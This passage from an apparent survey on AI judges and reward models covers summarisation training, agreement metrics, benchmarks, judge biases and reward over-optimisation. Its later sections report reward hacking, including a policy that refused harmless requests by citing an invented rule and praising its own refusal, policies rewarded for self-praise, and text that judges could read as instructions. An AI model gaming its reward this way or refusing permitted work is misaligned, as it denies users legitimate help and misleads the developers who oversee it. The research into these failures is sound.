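The team scored each summary on three measures: the share of its sentences that the document supports, the share of the document's key facts that it includes, and the share of its sentences that contain a key fact. For example, suppose a document has three key facts, and a four-sentence summary includes two of them, both in the same sentence. If the document supports three of the four sentences, the summary scores 75%, 67% and 25%, an average of 56%. The team treated a summary as good if it averaged at least 80%, and paired it with one at least 20 points lower. They then trained Llama 3 8B on these pairs with DPO. Human annotators checked the results on 70 documents.

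| Model | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B before training | 90.2% | 63.6% | 78.4% |
| After one overall score from an 8B judge | 86.8% | 66.9% | 82.6% |
| After one overall score from a 70B judge | 94.7% | 67.5% | 84.0% |
| After three overall scores from a 70B judge | 92.5% | 66.4% | 86.9% |
| After detailed checks by a 70B judge | 98.0% | 69.7% | 95.9% |
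| Llama 3 70B, no extra training | 95.3% | 65.9% | 79.2% |

Training with the weak judge made the summaries less faithful. Training with detailed checks made the small model outperform one almost nine times its size on all three measures. Overall scores probably worked less well because they mostly separated modern language models from older summarisers, so the training pairs taught the policy little about individual mistakes. Under the detailed checks, about a fifth of the summaries that counted as good came from the older systems.

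Omissions proved harder to fix than errors. Even the best model left out about 30% of the key facts. Training for completeness alone raised completeness by 5.7 points on an automatic test but slightly lowered faithfulness, while training for conciseness alone cut completeness by 9 points. A developer has to decide how to weight the three qualities, and Song and colleagues weighted them equally.

The study also casts some doubt on the value of human-written examples. Training Llama 3 8B to imitate the summaries that came with the documents lowered its faithfulness on the automatic test from 86.4% to 77.4%. Training on about 1,000 pairs based on human feedback did help, raising the average of the three measures from 63.2% to 66.6%. With 5,000 AI-labelled pairs the average reached 70.2%, but the sizes are too different for a fair comparison. Human feedback this detailed is expensive. Song and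 colleagues cite an earlier project that spent more than $30,000 on 2,025 summaries, or about $15 each.

Summaries of longer sources take more work to check, so human evaluation tends to be dropped where it would be most useful. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) rewards a model for covering the topics of several news articles at once. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to compare summaries because reading so many documents is heavy work. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model to an SFT model by 64 to 36, and by 57 to 43 when the order of the summaries was swapped. Adding ROUGE to the reward widened the lead to 78 to 22, or 71 to 29 after the swap. Overlap with a human-written summary, which ROUGE measures, can apparently still help as one part of a reward.

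### Current models with only a prompt

Many developers no longer train a summariser and instead ask a general-purpose model for a summary. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models from spring 2026 this way, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sources were Chinese web novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles, recorded talks and European Union laws in 24 languages. For each of 1,820 sources, three crowd workers ranked six summaries, one from each model and one written by a person, without knowing which was which.

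The human summary beat each model 66% to 90% of the time. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher for coherence. It is hard to know how thoroughly crowd workers checked summaries of sources as long as a serialised novel, but they agreed with one another fairly well.

On Reddit, by contrast, Lee's two policies had beaten the human summaries about 80% of the time. The results probably differ because Reddit users add a quick line to their posts, while editors and officials wrote many of the summaries in the 2026 study. The models might have seen the published summaries in training, so Liu and colleagues also paid 81 people to write 120 new ones, with up to two hours for each. With these, the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew slightly.

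Automatic fact-checking mostly agreed with this, but the result depended on what counted as evidence. Four methods split each summary into individual claims and looked for support in the source and on the web. On average, human-written summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the models' summaries. When the software could consult only the source, human-written summaries of science news scored lower, at 0.69 against an average of 0.74 for the models. Science writers often add background that is true but absent from the paper, and a check against the paper alone counts it as invention. A developer who used that check as a reward would train a model to leave out explanatory background.

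The models did worst on long sources. Liu and colleagues divided the scientific papers into three groups by length and had AI judges score the summaries. The human lead over the models in informativeness grew from 0.18 points for the shortest papers to 0.54 for the longest, and the lead in faithfulness grew from 0.26 to 0.57. In a separate test on book-length texts, *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) found that summaries by every model tested, including GPT-4o, often contained made-up information, especially in sentences unrelated to any key fact.

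Better prompts narrowed the gap a little. When Liu and colleagues told the models to list the most important claims and the evidence for them before writing, people's win rate for informativeness fell from 71% to 66%. Developers have released stronger models since, and a model trained specifically for summarising might also do better.

AI judges ranked the summaries much as the crowd workers did, preferring the human summary over each model's summary between 70% and 95% of the time. No model judged its own summaries in this comparison. The models could therefore recognise better summaries than they wrote when simply asked, so training on AI feedback could improve them, although nobody in the study trained a model on those rankings.

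## Which human judgements do AI judges reproduce, and which do they miss?

AI judges ranked long summaries much as crowd workers did, even though the same models could not write summaries as good. But agreement with people on one task is a poor predictor of agreement on another. A model can agree well with people when comparing chatbot replies but do no better than chance when comparing research plans.

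### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the response that a person picked. A judge that guesses will match the person on 50% of pairs, or on 25% of questions with four responses to choose from. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Guessing gives a kappa of 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. Agreement of 75% gives 0.50 when there are two options and 0.67 when there are four. Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when one answer is much more common. If people mark 90% of responses as harmless, a judge that marks every response as harmless will agree with them 90% of the time, but its kappa will be 0.

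Even a corrected agreement figure should be compared with how often people agree with one another. Suppose that in every pair, 80% of people would choose one response and 20% the other. Two people picked at random would then agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A judge that always chose the more popular response would agree with a randomly picked person 80% of the time. So a judge can exceed the human–human figure just by predicting the majority choice, and no judge could get above 80% on these labels.

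Human agreement varies widely between tasks. *TasteBench* (2026) compares models with untrained tasters at predicting how similar food products are in taste. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, cites the rate at which Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers who labelled Anthropic's dialogue dataset. Stiennon's team measured the same kind of agreement for Reddit summaries. The table shows how a judge with 75% agreement would compare.

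| Task | Yardstick | A judge at 75% would be |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing chatbot replies | 63% (researchers with crowd workers) | well above the human figure |
| Comparing how similar foods taste | 65% (the median untrained taster) | well above the human figure |
| Comparing Reddit summaries | about 77% (researchers with labellers) | about as good as a person |
| Picking the correct solution to a maths problem | 100% (the answer is known) | wrong one time in four |

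Some earlier results look better against these human baselines. PaLM 2 agreed with human labels on helpful dialogue 69% of the time, compared with 63% for Anthropic's researchers on the dataset as a whole. Its 78% agreement on summaries is about the human level. In *TasteBench*, the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 65.4%, almost the same as the median taster. Combining it with a statistical model raised the score to 68.3%, roughly what two tasters could achieve together.

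### Results by type of task

Researchers usually test judges on benchmarks, which are sets of responses with an answer key. RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, tests whether they pick the better of two responses. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), scores on it are now so high that it can barely separate good models from one another.

Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), has 1,865 test cases, and in most of them the judge has to find one good response among four. About 70% of the prompts are questions from real users that earlier benchmarks had not included. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Part of that drop comes from choosing among four responses instead of two. A judge that is right on 90% of pairs has to get three comparisons right to find the best of four, and if its errors are independent, it will succeed only 73%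 of the time.

The benchmark covers six areas:

- **Factuality:** choosing the response without false statements.
- **Precise instruction following:** checking an exact requirement, such as a ban on a certain word.
- **Maths:** finding the correct solution.
- **Safety:** recognising when a model should comply with a request and when it should refuse.
- **Focus:** preferring a response that stays on the question.
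- **Ties:** giving similar scores to equally good answers. If the prompt is to name a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" should score about the same.

Precise instruction following was the hardest of these for the leading reward models in 2025, which scored below 40% when guessing would give 25%. People find many of these requirements tedious but not difficult to check, so the low scores probably reflect missed details more than poor judgement of quality. Newer models may score higher, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, which covers 188 test subjects, still lists the benchmark as not saturated.

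Comparing scores from different papers is risky because researchers use different parts of the benchmark. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the ties, since its judges must name a single best response. *RM-OPD* (2026) keeps only the maths and safety questions, 633 in all, and converts them into pairs. Guessing would therefore score 25% in the first study and 50% in the second.

JudgeBench, from 2024, tests whether a judge can recognise the correct answer to a hard question about maths, code, reasoning or general knowledge. It has 620 pairs of responses, each with one right and one wrong answer. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* reports that GPT-4o and the top reward models reach only about 64% accuracy. GPT-4o is now old, and current models solve much harder problems, so that figure is a poor guide to the best judges of late 2026. But it shows that a judge that does well on chat can still prefer a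 plausible wrong solution.

Another benchmark, PPE Correctness, is closer to how training uses a reward model. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes it as 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, from which the reward model must pick a correct one. A reward model that is usually right about pairs can still fail here if it gives one wrong answer a very high score.

More specialised benchmarks have followed. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on sequences that mix text and images. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) lists other benchmarks for instruction following, answers that cite retrieved documents, and AI agents, and concludes that results depend heavily on the task and the field. It also points out a weakness in an earlier legal benchmark, for which language models alone produced the answer key. A high score on that benchmark shows agreement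 with other models, but not necessarily with lawyers.

Most of the large benchmarks favour questions with checkable answers. *RM-OPD*'s final evaluation uses eight benchmarks with 35,184 test samples, all in mathematics, code or safety. There is much less testing of judgements such as whether a story is moving or a research plan is worth a year's work, because nobody can write an answer key for them without asking people. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) reports that researchers doubt whether accuracy on fixed benchmarks predicts how well a model will turn out after training. The experiments by Lee's and Raychev's teams support those doubts.

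### Position, length, style and family

Some errors follow a pattern, and a developer can measure these and sometimes correct them.

Many judges favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), swapping the order of two research proposals changed the probability that a model gave to one of them by up to 25 percentage points. The usual correction is to run both orders and average the results, as Lee and colleagues did. This stops either position from gaining an advantage, but if a judge gives 0.62 to whichever response comes first, both responses average 0.50 and the label doesn't show which is better. In the *TASTE* tests, the models that changed most when the order changed were also less accurate after averaging.

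Another common approach is to show the judge each pair once, in random order. This takes half as many judgements as showing both orders and is fair on average, but it doesn't remove the error that order causes in individual labels.

Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's human preference labels and found a correlation of 0.16 between a response's score and its length, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When Wu swapped the winner and loser in a random half of the pairs, so that the labels contained no information about quality, the correlation rose to 0.39. This suggests that a reward model with nothing useful to learn from its labels scores responses partly by length.

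Lee and colleagues adjusted human ratings for length. Developers can do the same with an AI judge's preferences, though in both cases the adjustment risks discounting useful detail.

RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, separates style from content. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), each test has a right and a wrong response, both written in three styles that range from plain to elaborate. The benchmark compares every version of the right response with every version of the wrong one, which makes nine comparisons. The styles match in three of them. The right response is more elaborate in another three, which count as easy, and plainer in the last three, which count as hard.

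A judge that ignored style would do equally well on all three groups. In the benchmark's original tests, leading reward models averaged 46.6% on the hard comparisons, slightly worse than guessing. The grid measures this bias but doesn't remove it. A developer could rewrite both responses in the same style before judging them, but the rewriting model might add or correct mistakes. For a poem or a speech, style is also part of what needs judging.

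A judge may give higher marks to text that it wrote itself or that resembles its own. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the win rates that models gave their own answers with the win rates that people gave them. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and an early version of Claude gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference. These models are long out of date, and the study had too little data to be sure that the effect was real.

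The obvious correction is to use a judge from a different developer, or to leave out each model's verdicts on its own output, as Liu and colleagues did with summaries. This may not be enough if models from different developers have learned from the same data. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* warns that RewardBench's design favours reward models trained on preference data from GPT-4, whoever built them.

A bias that looks small on a benchmark can grow during training, because the policy learns to produce whatever the judge overrates.

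### Expert judgement

Most tests so far use labels from crowd workers or questions with known answers. Baig and colleagues, working with Anthropic, instead tested whether models could predict the preferences of experienced researchers. Their benchmark, TASTE, consists of pairs of proposals for AI safety research. No automatic check can determine which proposal is better, and a poor choice could waste months of work.

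The team had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as why defences that do well on a benchmark keep failing in practice. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience then scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them assessed each group of three proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. They also reported how confident they were.

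The experts' initial individual preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, about what guessing would produce. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements made with strong confidence. The team then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, on which the estimated human agreement was 77%.

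That estimate is indirect, because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. The team instead took one score for each proposal from researchers outside the original discussion and checked which was higher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the models, at 60%. The others scored as low as 41%, and guessing could have produced any of their scores. They included Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so doing well on those tests does not guarantee agreement with these experts. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The benchmark therefore can't reliably rank the models, but the gap between 60% and 77% is less likely to be due to chance.

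More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest, but didn't consistently help the other models. Showing models examples of the researchers' preferences improved some, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but not Opus 5. The models' written explanations suggest that they used the examples to form crude rules, for example about which techniques a particular researcher liked.

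The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Their explanations relied on the question in 42% of cases when both proposals answered the same question, and in 5% when the questions differed. Only 18 pairs shared a question. On the other 74, Fable 5 scored 69%. If that figure comes from the same settings as its overall 60%, Fable 5 got only about a quarter of the 18 right, which is a consistent error and not just weak judgement. Removing the question from the prompt improved the models' results on those pairs by 17 points. A bias towards their own writing can't explain the failures, since the same model wrote every proposal.

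In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that the researchers could discuss their judgements and the models could not. One of the benchmark's creators replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader thought both sides had too little information, because the researchers spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal and the models had no web search. Nobody has shown that a discussion between models would close the gap, but the result does not mean that a single expert looking briefly at two proposals would be right 77% of the time.

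Models also had trouble judging research on a larger benchmark, *SoundnessBench* (2026). Ho, Liu and colleagues asked 12 leading models whether the methods in 1,099 real machine-learning proposals were sound, and checked their answers against labels based on peer reviewers' opinions. Experts also judged 327 of the proposals directly. The paper's summary reports a persistent optimism bias, meaning that the models were too willing to approve proposals. A test that only compares pairs of proposals could miss this bias entirely, because a judge that adds a point to every score still ranks them in the same order. The bias matters when the judge has to decide whether a proposal is good enough to fund.

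Experts can also be wrong, so agreeing with them does not make a judgement correct. Some of the disagreements in TASTE might be the experts' mistakes, and only carrying out the proposed research could show which.

### Particular people and groups

A judge that perfectly predicts what the typical person prefers may still be wrong about many individuals. Suppose 60% of users want short answers and 40% want detailed ones, and both groups feel strongly. A judge that always prefers the short answer agrees with users 60% of the time on average, but never with those who want detailed answers.

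A single label hides disagreement between two groups of users. If one person labels each pair, the dataset records only the preference of that person's group. If many people vote and the developer keeps the majority choice, the smaller group's preference disappears from the data. A soft label of 0.60 keeps the proportion but doesn't show that users fall into two groups, because the figure would be the same if every user slightly preferred short answers.

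If 60% of users prefer a short answer and 40% prefer a detailed one, a reward model using the Bradley–Terry formula scores the short answer 0.41 higher, as though everyone shared one slightly uncertain preference. A policy that maximises this score will write short answers for everyone. More labels from the same population would make the estimate of 0.41 more precise but would not help the users who want detail.

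Wu cites earlier work in which people's preferences diverged on more than 30% of examples in preference datasets, because of systematic differences rather than random error. For example, people may read an unclear request differently or disagree about when a refusal is appropriate.

A judge needs information about an individual to serve that person. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that asks home buyers for their preferences and writes property descriptions to match. Its evaluation uses both real people and AI feedback. The participants disagreed about writing style, so no single style could have been best for all of them. A language model can play a buyer from a list of stated preferences, but the list may omit one that would decide the buyer's judgement, such as a dislike of sales talk that the buyer never thought to mention.

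Examples of past choices can fill some of these gaps, but models drew crude rules from the examples in TASTE. A few choices usually fit many explanations. For example, somebody who picks three short answers may like brevity, or may have asked three simple questions.

A developer could also keep separate labels for different groups and train the judge to predict each group's labels. The predictions could then show that two groups disagree, but however accurate they were, people would still have to decide whose preference should count. That decision belongs to the first kind of human input, saying what is wanted.

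### When the human labels are unreliable

If people judge inconsistently, an AI judge's failure to match them may not be much of a fault. Wu argues against human labels with an experiment on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has swapped the option one chose for another.

Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of chatbot responses, as they would in an ordinary labelling job. After each choice, they had to explain it on a new page that showed the response they had picked. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected response instead. People did not notice 91% of these switches, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

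Many then justified a choice they had not made. One person chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus appearing in the morning sky. The next page instead showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. In other cases, people gave reasons that fitted their original choice and seemed not to have taken in the switched text.

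The experiment is strong evidence against trusting annotators' written explanations. It is weaker evidence against trusting their choices, because the switch happened after the choice, when participants could no longer see the two responses side by side. They may have judged carefully and then forgotten, or skimmed the new page because they trusted it. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which is a more direct sign that their choices were unreliable. But that disagreement reflects real differences of opinion as well as carelessness, and some pairs were probably close to equal in quality.

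AI judges had related weaknesses. Wu asked 15 models to choose between two responses, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine models almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false statement between 4% and 33% of the time. When the first reply gave the choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Several models had apparently been checking the claim against their earlier text rather than judging the responses again.

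Social pressure had a much larger effect. When the experimenter described a model's choice correctly but pressed it to change that choice, the median model did so 91.4% of the time. Ordinary labelling software requests one verdict and never challenges it, so this weakness would not affect the labels. It would matter if a developer let the policy defend its outputs to the judge, or had several judges debate.

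Wu tested how much damage bad labels do by training two sizes of reward model on Anthropic's human labels, with some reversed at random. Reversing 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and accuracy was still above 61% with 30% reversed. But the average gap between the scores of the better and worse responses shrank much faster. For the smaller model, it halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed, compared with about 33% for the larger one.

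Accuracy counts only which response a reward model scores higher, not by how much. A model that scores a good response 2 points above a bad one and a model that scores it 0.1 above are both correct, but the second gives the policy much less to learn from. A developer who checks only accuracy could miss a serious problem with the labels.

The harm from wrong labels also depends on which pairs they belong to. Reversing 30% of the labels did little harm when they came from the pairs with the clearest winners, but nearly destroyed the signal when they came from the closest pairs. AI judges were also more likely to accept a false account of their choice when their original preference was weak. Random errors on easy pairs are therefore less worrying than errors on close pairs, where both people and models are least reliable.

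Labels can still be wrong when AI replaces human raters. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI ratings, contained a scoring bug for months. Wu notes that someone found the bug by inspecting the data by hand. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

Unreliable human labels are a good reason to use an AI judge when people's errors are mostly random and the judge predicts the typical person well, as on short summaries. This argument doesn't apply to expert research judgement, where the best model fell short of labels that had already passed a reliability test. It also doesn't apply when two groups disagree for good reasons, because then neither group's labels are mistakes.

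People can also produce more reliable labels if they have time. In TASTE, discussions and confidence ratings raised agreement from 53% to 68%, before any filtering by score. The schedule allowed each researcher 30 minutes per question, including discussion. With four researchers and 45 questions, that comes to about 90 hours of expert work for 92 usable comparisons, or roughly an hour each.

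## What happens when a model is trained hard against an AI judge?

Agreement figures measure how a judge performs on responses collected before the test. During training, the policy moves towards responses that the judge overrates, so a judge that is accurate on ordinary responses can still be a poor training target.

Suppose a policy can give 100 answers to a question and starts equally likely to give each one. Twenty are good, and the judge gives each of them 2 points. It correctly gives 0 points to 75 of the bad answers, but it gives 3 points to each of the other five, perhaps because they sound confident. The judge is right about 95 of the 100 answers. Each round of training doubles an answer's probability once for every point it scored. This multiplies the probability of each good answer by 4 and of each overrated bad answer by 8. All the probabilities are then scaled to add up to 100%.

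| Round | Judge's average score | Good answers | Answers the judge is right about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 20% | 95% |
| 1 | 1.44 | 41% | 79% |
| 2 | 2.24 | 45% | 55% |
| 3 | 2.62 | 33% | 35% |
| 4 | 2.79 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 2.89 | 11% | 11% |

The judge is the same in every row. At first, good answers become more common because the policy mostly drops answers that the judge was right to reject. Then the five mistakes crowd out the good answers, while the judge's average score keeps rising. If the judge had given those five answers 1 point instead of 3, it would still have been wrong about them, but training would have ended with almost nothing but good answers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues more generally that results depend on how accurate the reward is among the best responses, not on its overall accuracy.

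### Measuring the rise and fall

OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), before AI judges were common in training. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they treated the score of a reward model with six billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices and optimised policies against these proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell.

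The team optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy doesn't learn at all: the software draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

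Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

A higher α makes the gold score rise faster, and a higher β makes it start falling sooner. For example, with α at 1 and β at 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, equivalent to choosing the best of about 150 responses, and the entire gain is gone by d = 4. The team chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

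Larger reward models led to higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every reward model size, so the improvement came from a lower β. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, but those of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy.

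*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a formula for how much extra comparisons help. The achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit on the gain by only about 41%. Cheap AI labels therefore help less than their price suggests. The formula also assumes that label errors are random. If a judge has a consistent blind spot, more labels will only make the reward model reproduce that blind spot more precisely.

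The problem also occurs in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality, and correcting for length did not eliminate the pattern.

### AI judges and open-ended text

Several teams have trained policies against language models that scored open-ended answers, then checked the results with a measure not used in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) and *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) both used medical and science questions, with a rubric for each question. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) deliberately introduced a flaw by adding a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer had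 a certain feature, such as praise for itself. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) followed Gao's design, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and smaller judges trained on its scores.

| Experiment | Training judge | Independent measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medical | GPT-4o-mini | Panel of three leading models | Share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% |
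| The same, stronger judge | GPT-OSS-120B | The same panel | Share stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Yang and colleagues, medical | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Judge's score rose to 72%; Claude's peaked at 31%, then declined |
| The same, science | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak |
| Wang and colleagues, medical | Qwen3.5-27B with a bonus for self-praise | HealthBench, a medical benchmark | Fell from 42.8 to 36.1; rose to 47.4 without the bonus |
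| Liu and colleagues, general requests | Qwen3 models that score without reasoning | gpt-oss-120b | Most policies got 9 out of 9 from their own judge; gold scores fell |

The independent measures are also AI models and could be wrong. But if Claude were just a stricter marker than GPT-4o-mini, its scores would be lower throughout, which would not explain why they fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose. Results on HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote, also agreed with those of Mahmoud's panel. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini reached its highest HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

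Many of the exploits were ordinary marking errors. GPT-4o-mini gave credit to answers that met only half of a criterion, hinted at a required point without stating it, or stayed on the right topic without making the right claim. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of error in almost the same proportions, but about a seventh as often.

Training against an AI judge can also produce real improvements. In most of these experiments, the independent score rose before it fell. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a small blind test in which non-experts preferred the trained policy in 50.7% of comparisons and the original in 8.7%, with the rest tied.

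### Which mistakes a policy finds

In the toy case, the policy could already give the five bad answers. A real policy can exploit a judge's mistake only if it sometimes produces the output that triggers the mistake. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this with 14 kinds of empty or irrelevant answer to maths problems. For each kind, they multiplied how often the policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. With 256 responses per training step, an answer that makes up 1% of responses and is accepted 80% of the time earns about two rewards per step. An answer that is always accepted but appears only once in 10,000 responses earns almost none.

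The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. Each time, it first exploited the flaw with the highest product. The flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of the 12. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. The policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited the less accurate model on which that judge was based (93.3%) in only one. All 12 runs with exploitation involved hard problems, where correct answers are rare and an accepted trick may be the only rewarded response to a problem.

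The researchers first trained the policy to produce these answers occasionally. Without that step, it did not exploit the judges in 300 training steps. The judges had reference answers, so the results may not carry over fully to essays or advice. Still, a developer could use the same calculation to look for likely exploits before training begins.

### Limiting drift and stopping early

RLHF usually maximises the reward minus a drift penalty of τ times the KL divergence. In the toy case, τ determines where in the table training settles. A τ of 0.72 gives round 2, the best row, while a weaker penalty of 0.36 gives round 4, where the policy is no better than when it started. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, regardless of whether it moves towards the good answers or the five bad ones.

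Gao and colleagues likewise found that the penalty worked much like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though they warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Liu and colleagues also tried a penalty with judges that scored without reasoning, and the policies still hacked the judges.

A developer needs a signal other than the judge's score to know when to stop training. In Mahmoud's runs with GPT-4o-mini, that score was still at or near its highest when training ended. A better judge can provide that signal, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so Yang and colleagues used it only every 20 steps.

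Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training that needs no second judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In every run, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. But the panel used the same rubric, so the signal can't detect problems the rubric leaves out. Stopping training also leaves the judge's flaws in place, and the policy improves no further.

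### Newer judges and more judges

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how much fresh comparisons help by repeating the RLHF process four times. A larger reward model made the comparisons in place of people. In each round, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's responses, trained a new reward model and trained the policy on it. The gap between proxy and gold scores tended to shrink, and keeping the comparisons from every round worked best. But most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The policy had only 410 million parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

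A developer can also change the rubric during training. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria once they no longer separate the policy's better answers from its worse ones. Yang and colleagues instead leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't always raise the reward. On science questions, dropping about half the criteria reduced the fall in Claude's score from 21.5 points to 16.4.

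Using several judges should help if they make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that combining reward models reduced reward hacking, but some exploits survived because every model had the same weakness. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, averaged the verdicts of four language models, including the one being trained, on school maths answers. Accuracy rose at first but still collapsed, much as it did when the model being trained was the only judge.

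Giving the judge a few correct answers helped more than adding judges. When Rentschler and Roberts gave it the correct answers to 1% of the problems, training became largely stable, with only a slight loss of accuracy. This remedy requires questions with known answers, so it can't be used for tasks such as writing a short story.

### Judges that reason

Reasoning judges at first appeared to solve the problem. Liu and colleagues trained judges with four and eight billion parameters to reproduce both the written reasoning and the scores of gpt-oss-120b. Policies trained against these judges also got high scores from gpt-oss-120b, and the scores kept rising.

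The researchers then inspected about 100 responses from one such policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B. It consistently refused harmless requests, claimed that an invented rule forbade them, and added text praising the refusal. The researchers rewrote the instructions to gpt-oss-120b several times to warn it about the trick, but it still gave the responses high scores. GPT-4.1, the judge on a separate benchmark, preferred the policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

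Agreement with the gold judge did not predict this. Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, agreed with it almost as well, but policies trained against them fooled only their own judge. Copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning probably also copied its weaknesses, so whatever fooled the small judge fooled the large one too. People found the failure by reading the outputs, and a developer who relied on the gold score would have missed it.

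### What is different about AI judges

Policies also exploit reward models trained on human labels, and OpenAI's robot hand fooled people directly, but AI judges have some weaknesses of their own. A language model judge reads the response as part of its prompt, so a policy can learn to write text that the judge treats as instructions or as part of the user's request. A refusal followed by a paragraph praising it would probably not persuade a person.

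AI judges from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". They tested judges from four laboratories at a strict setting. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. A second AI judge may have learned from much the same text as the first, so it may not bring the different knowledge and habits that a second human annotator does.

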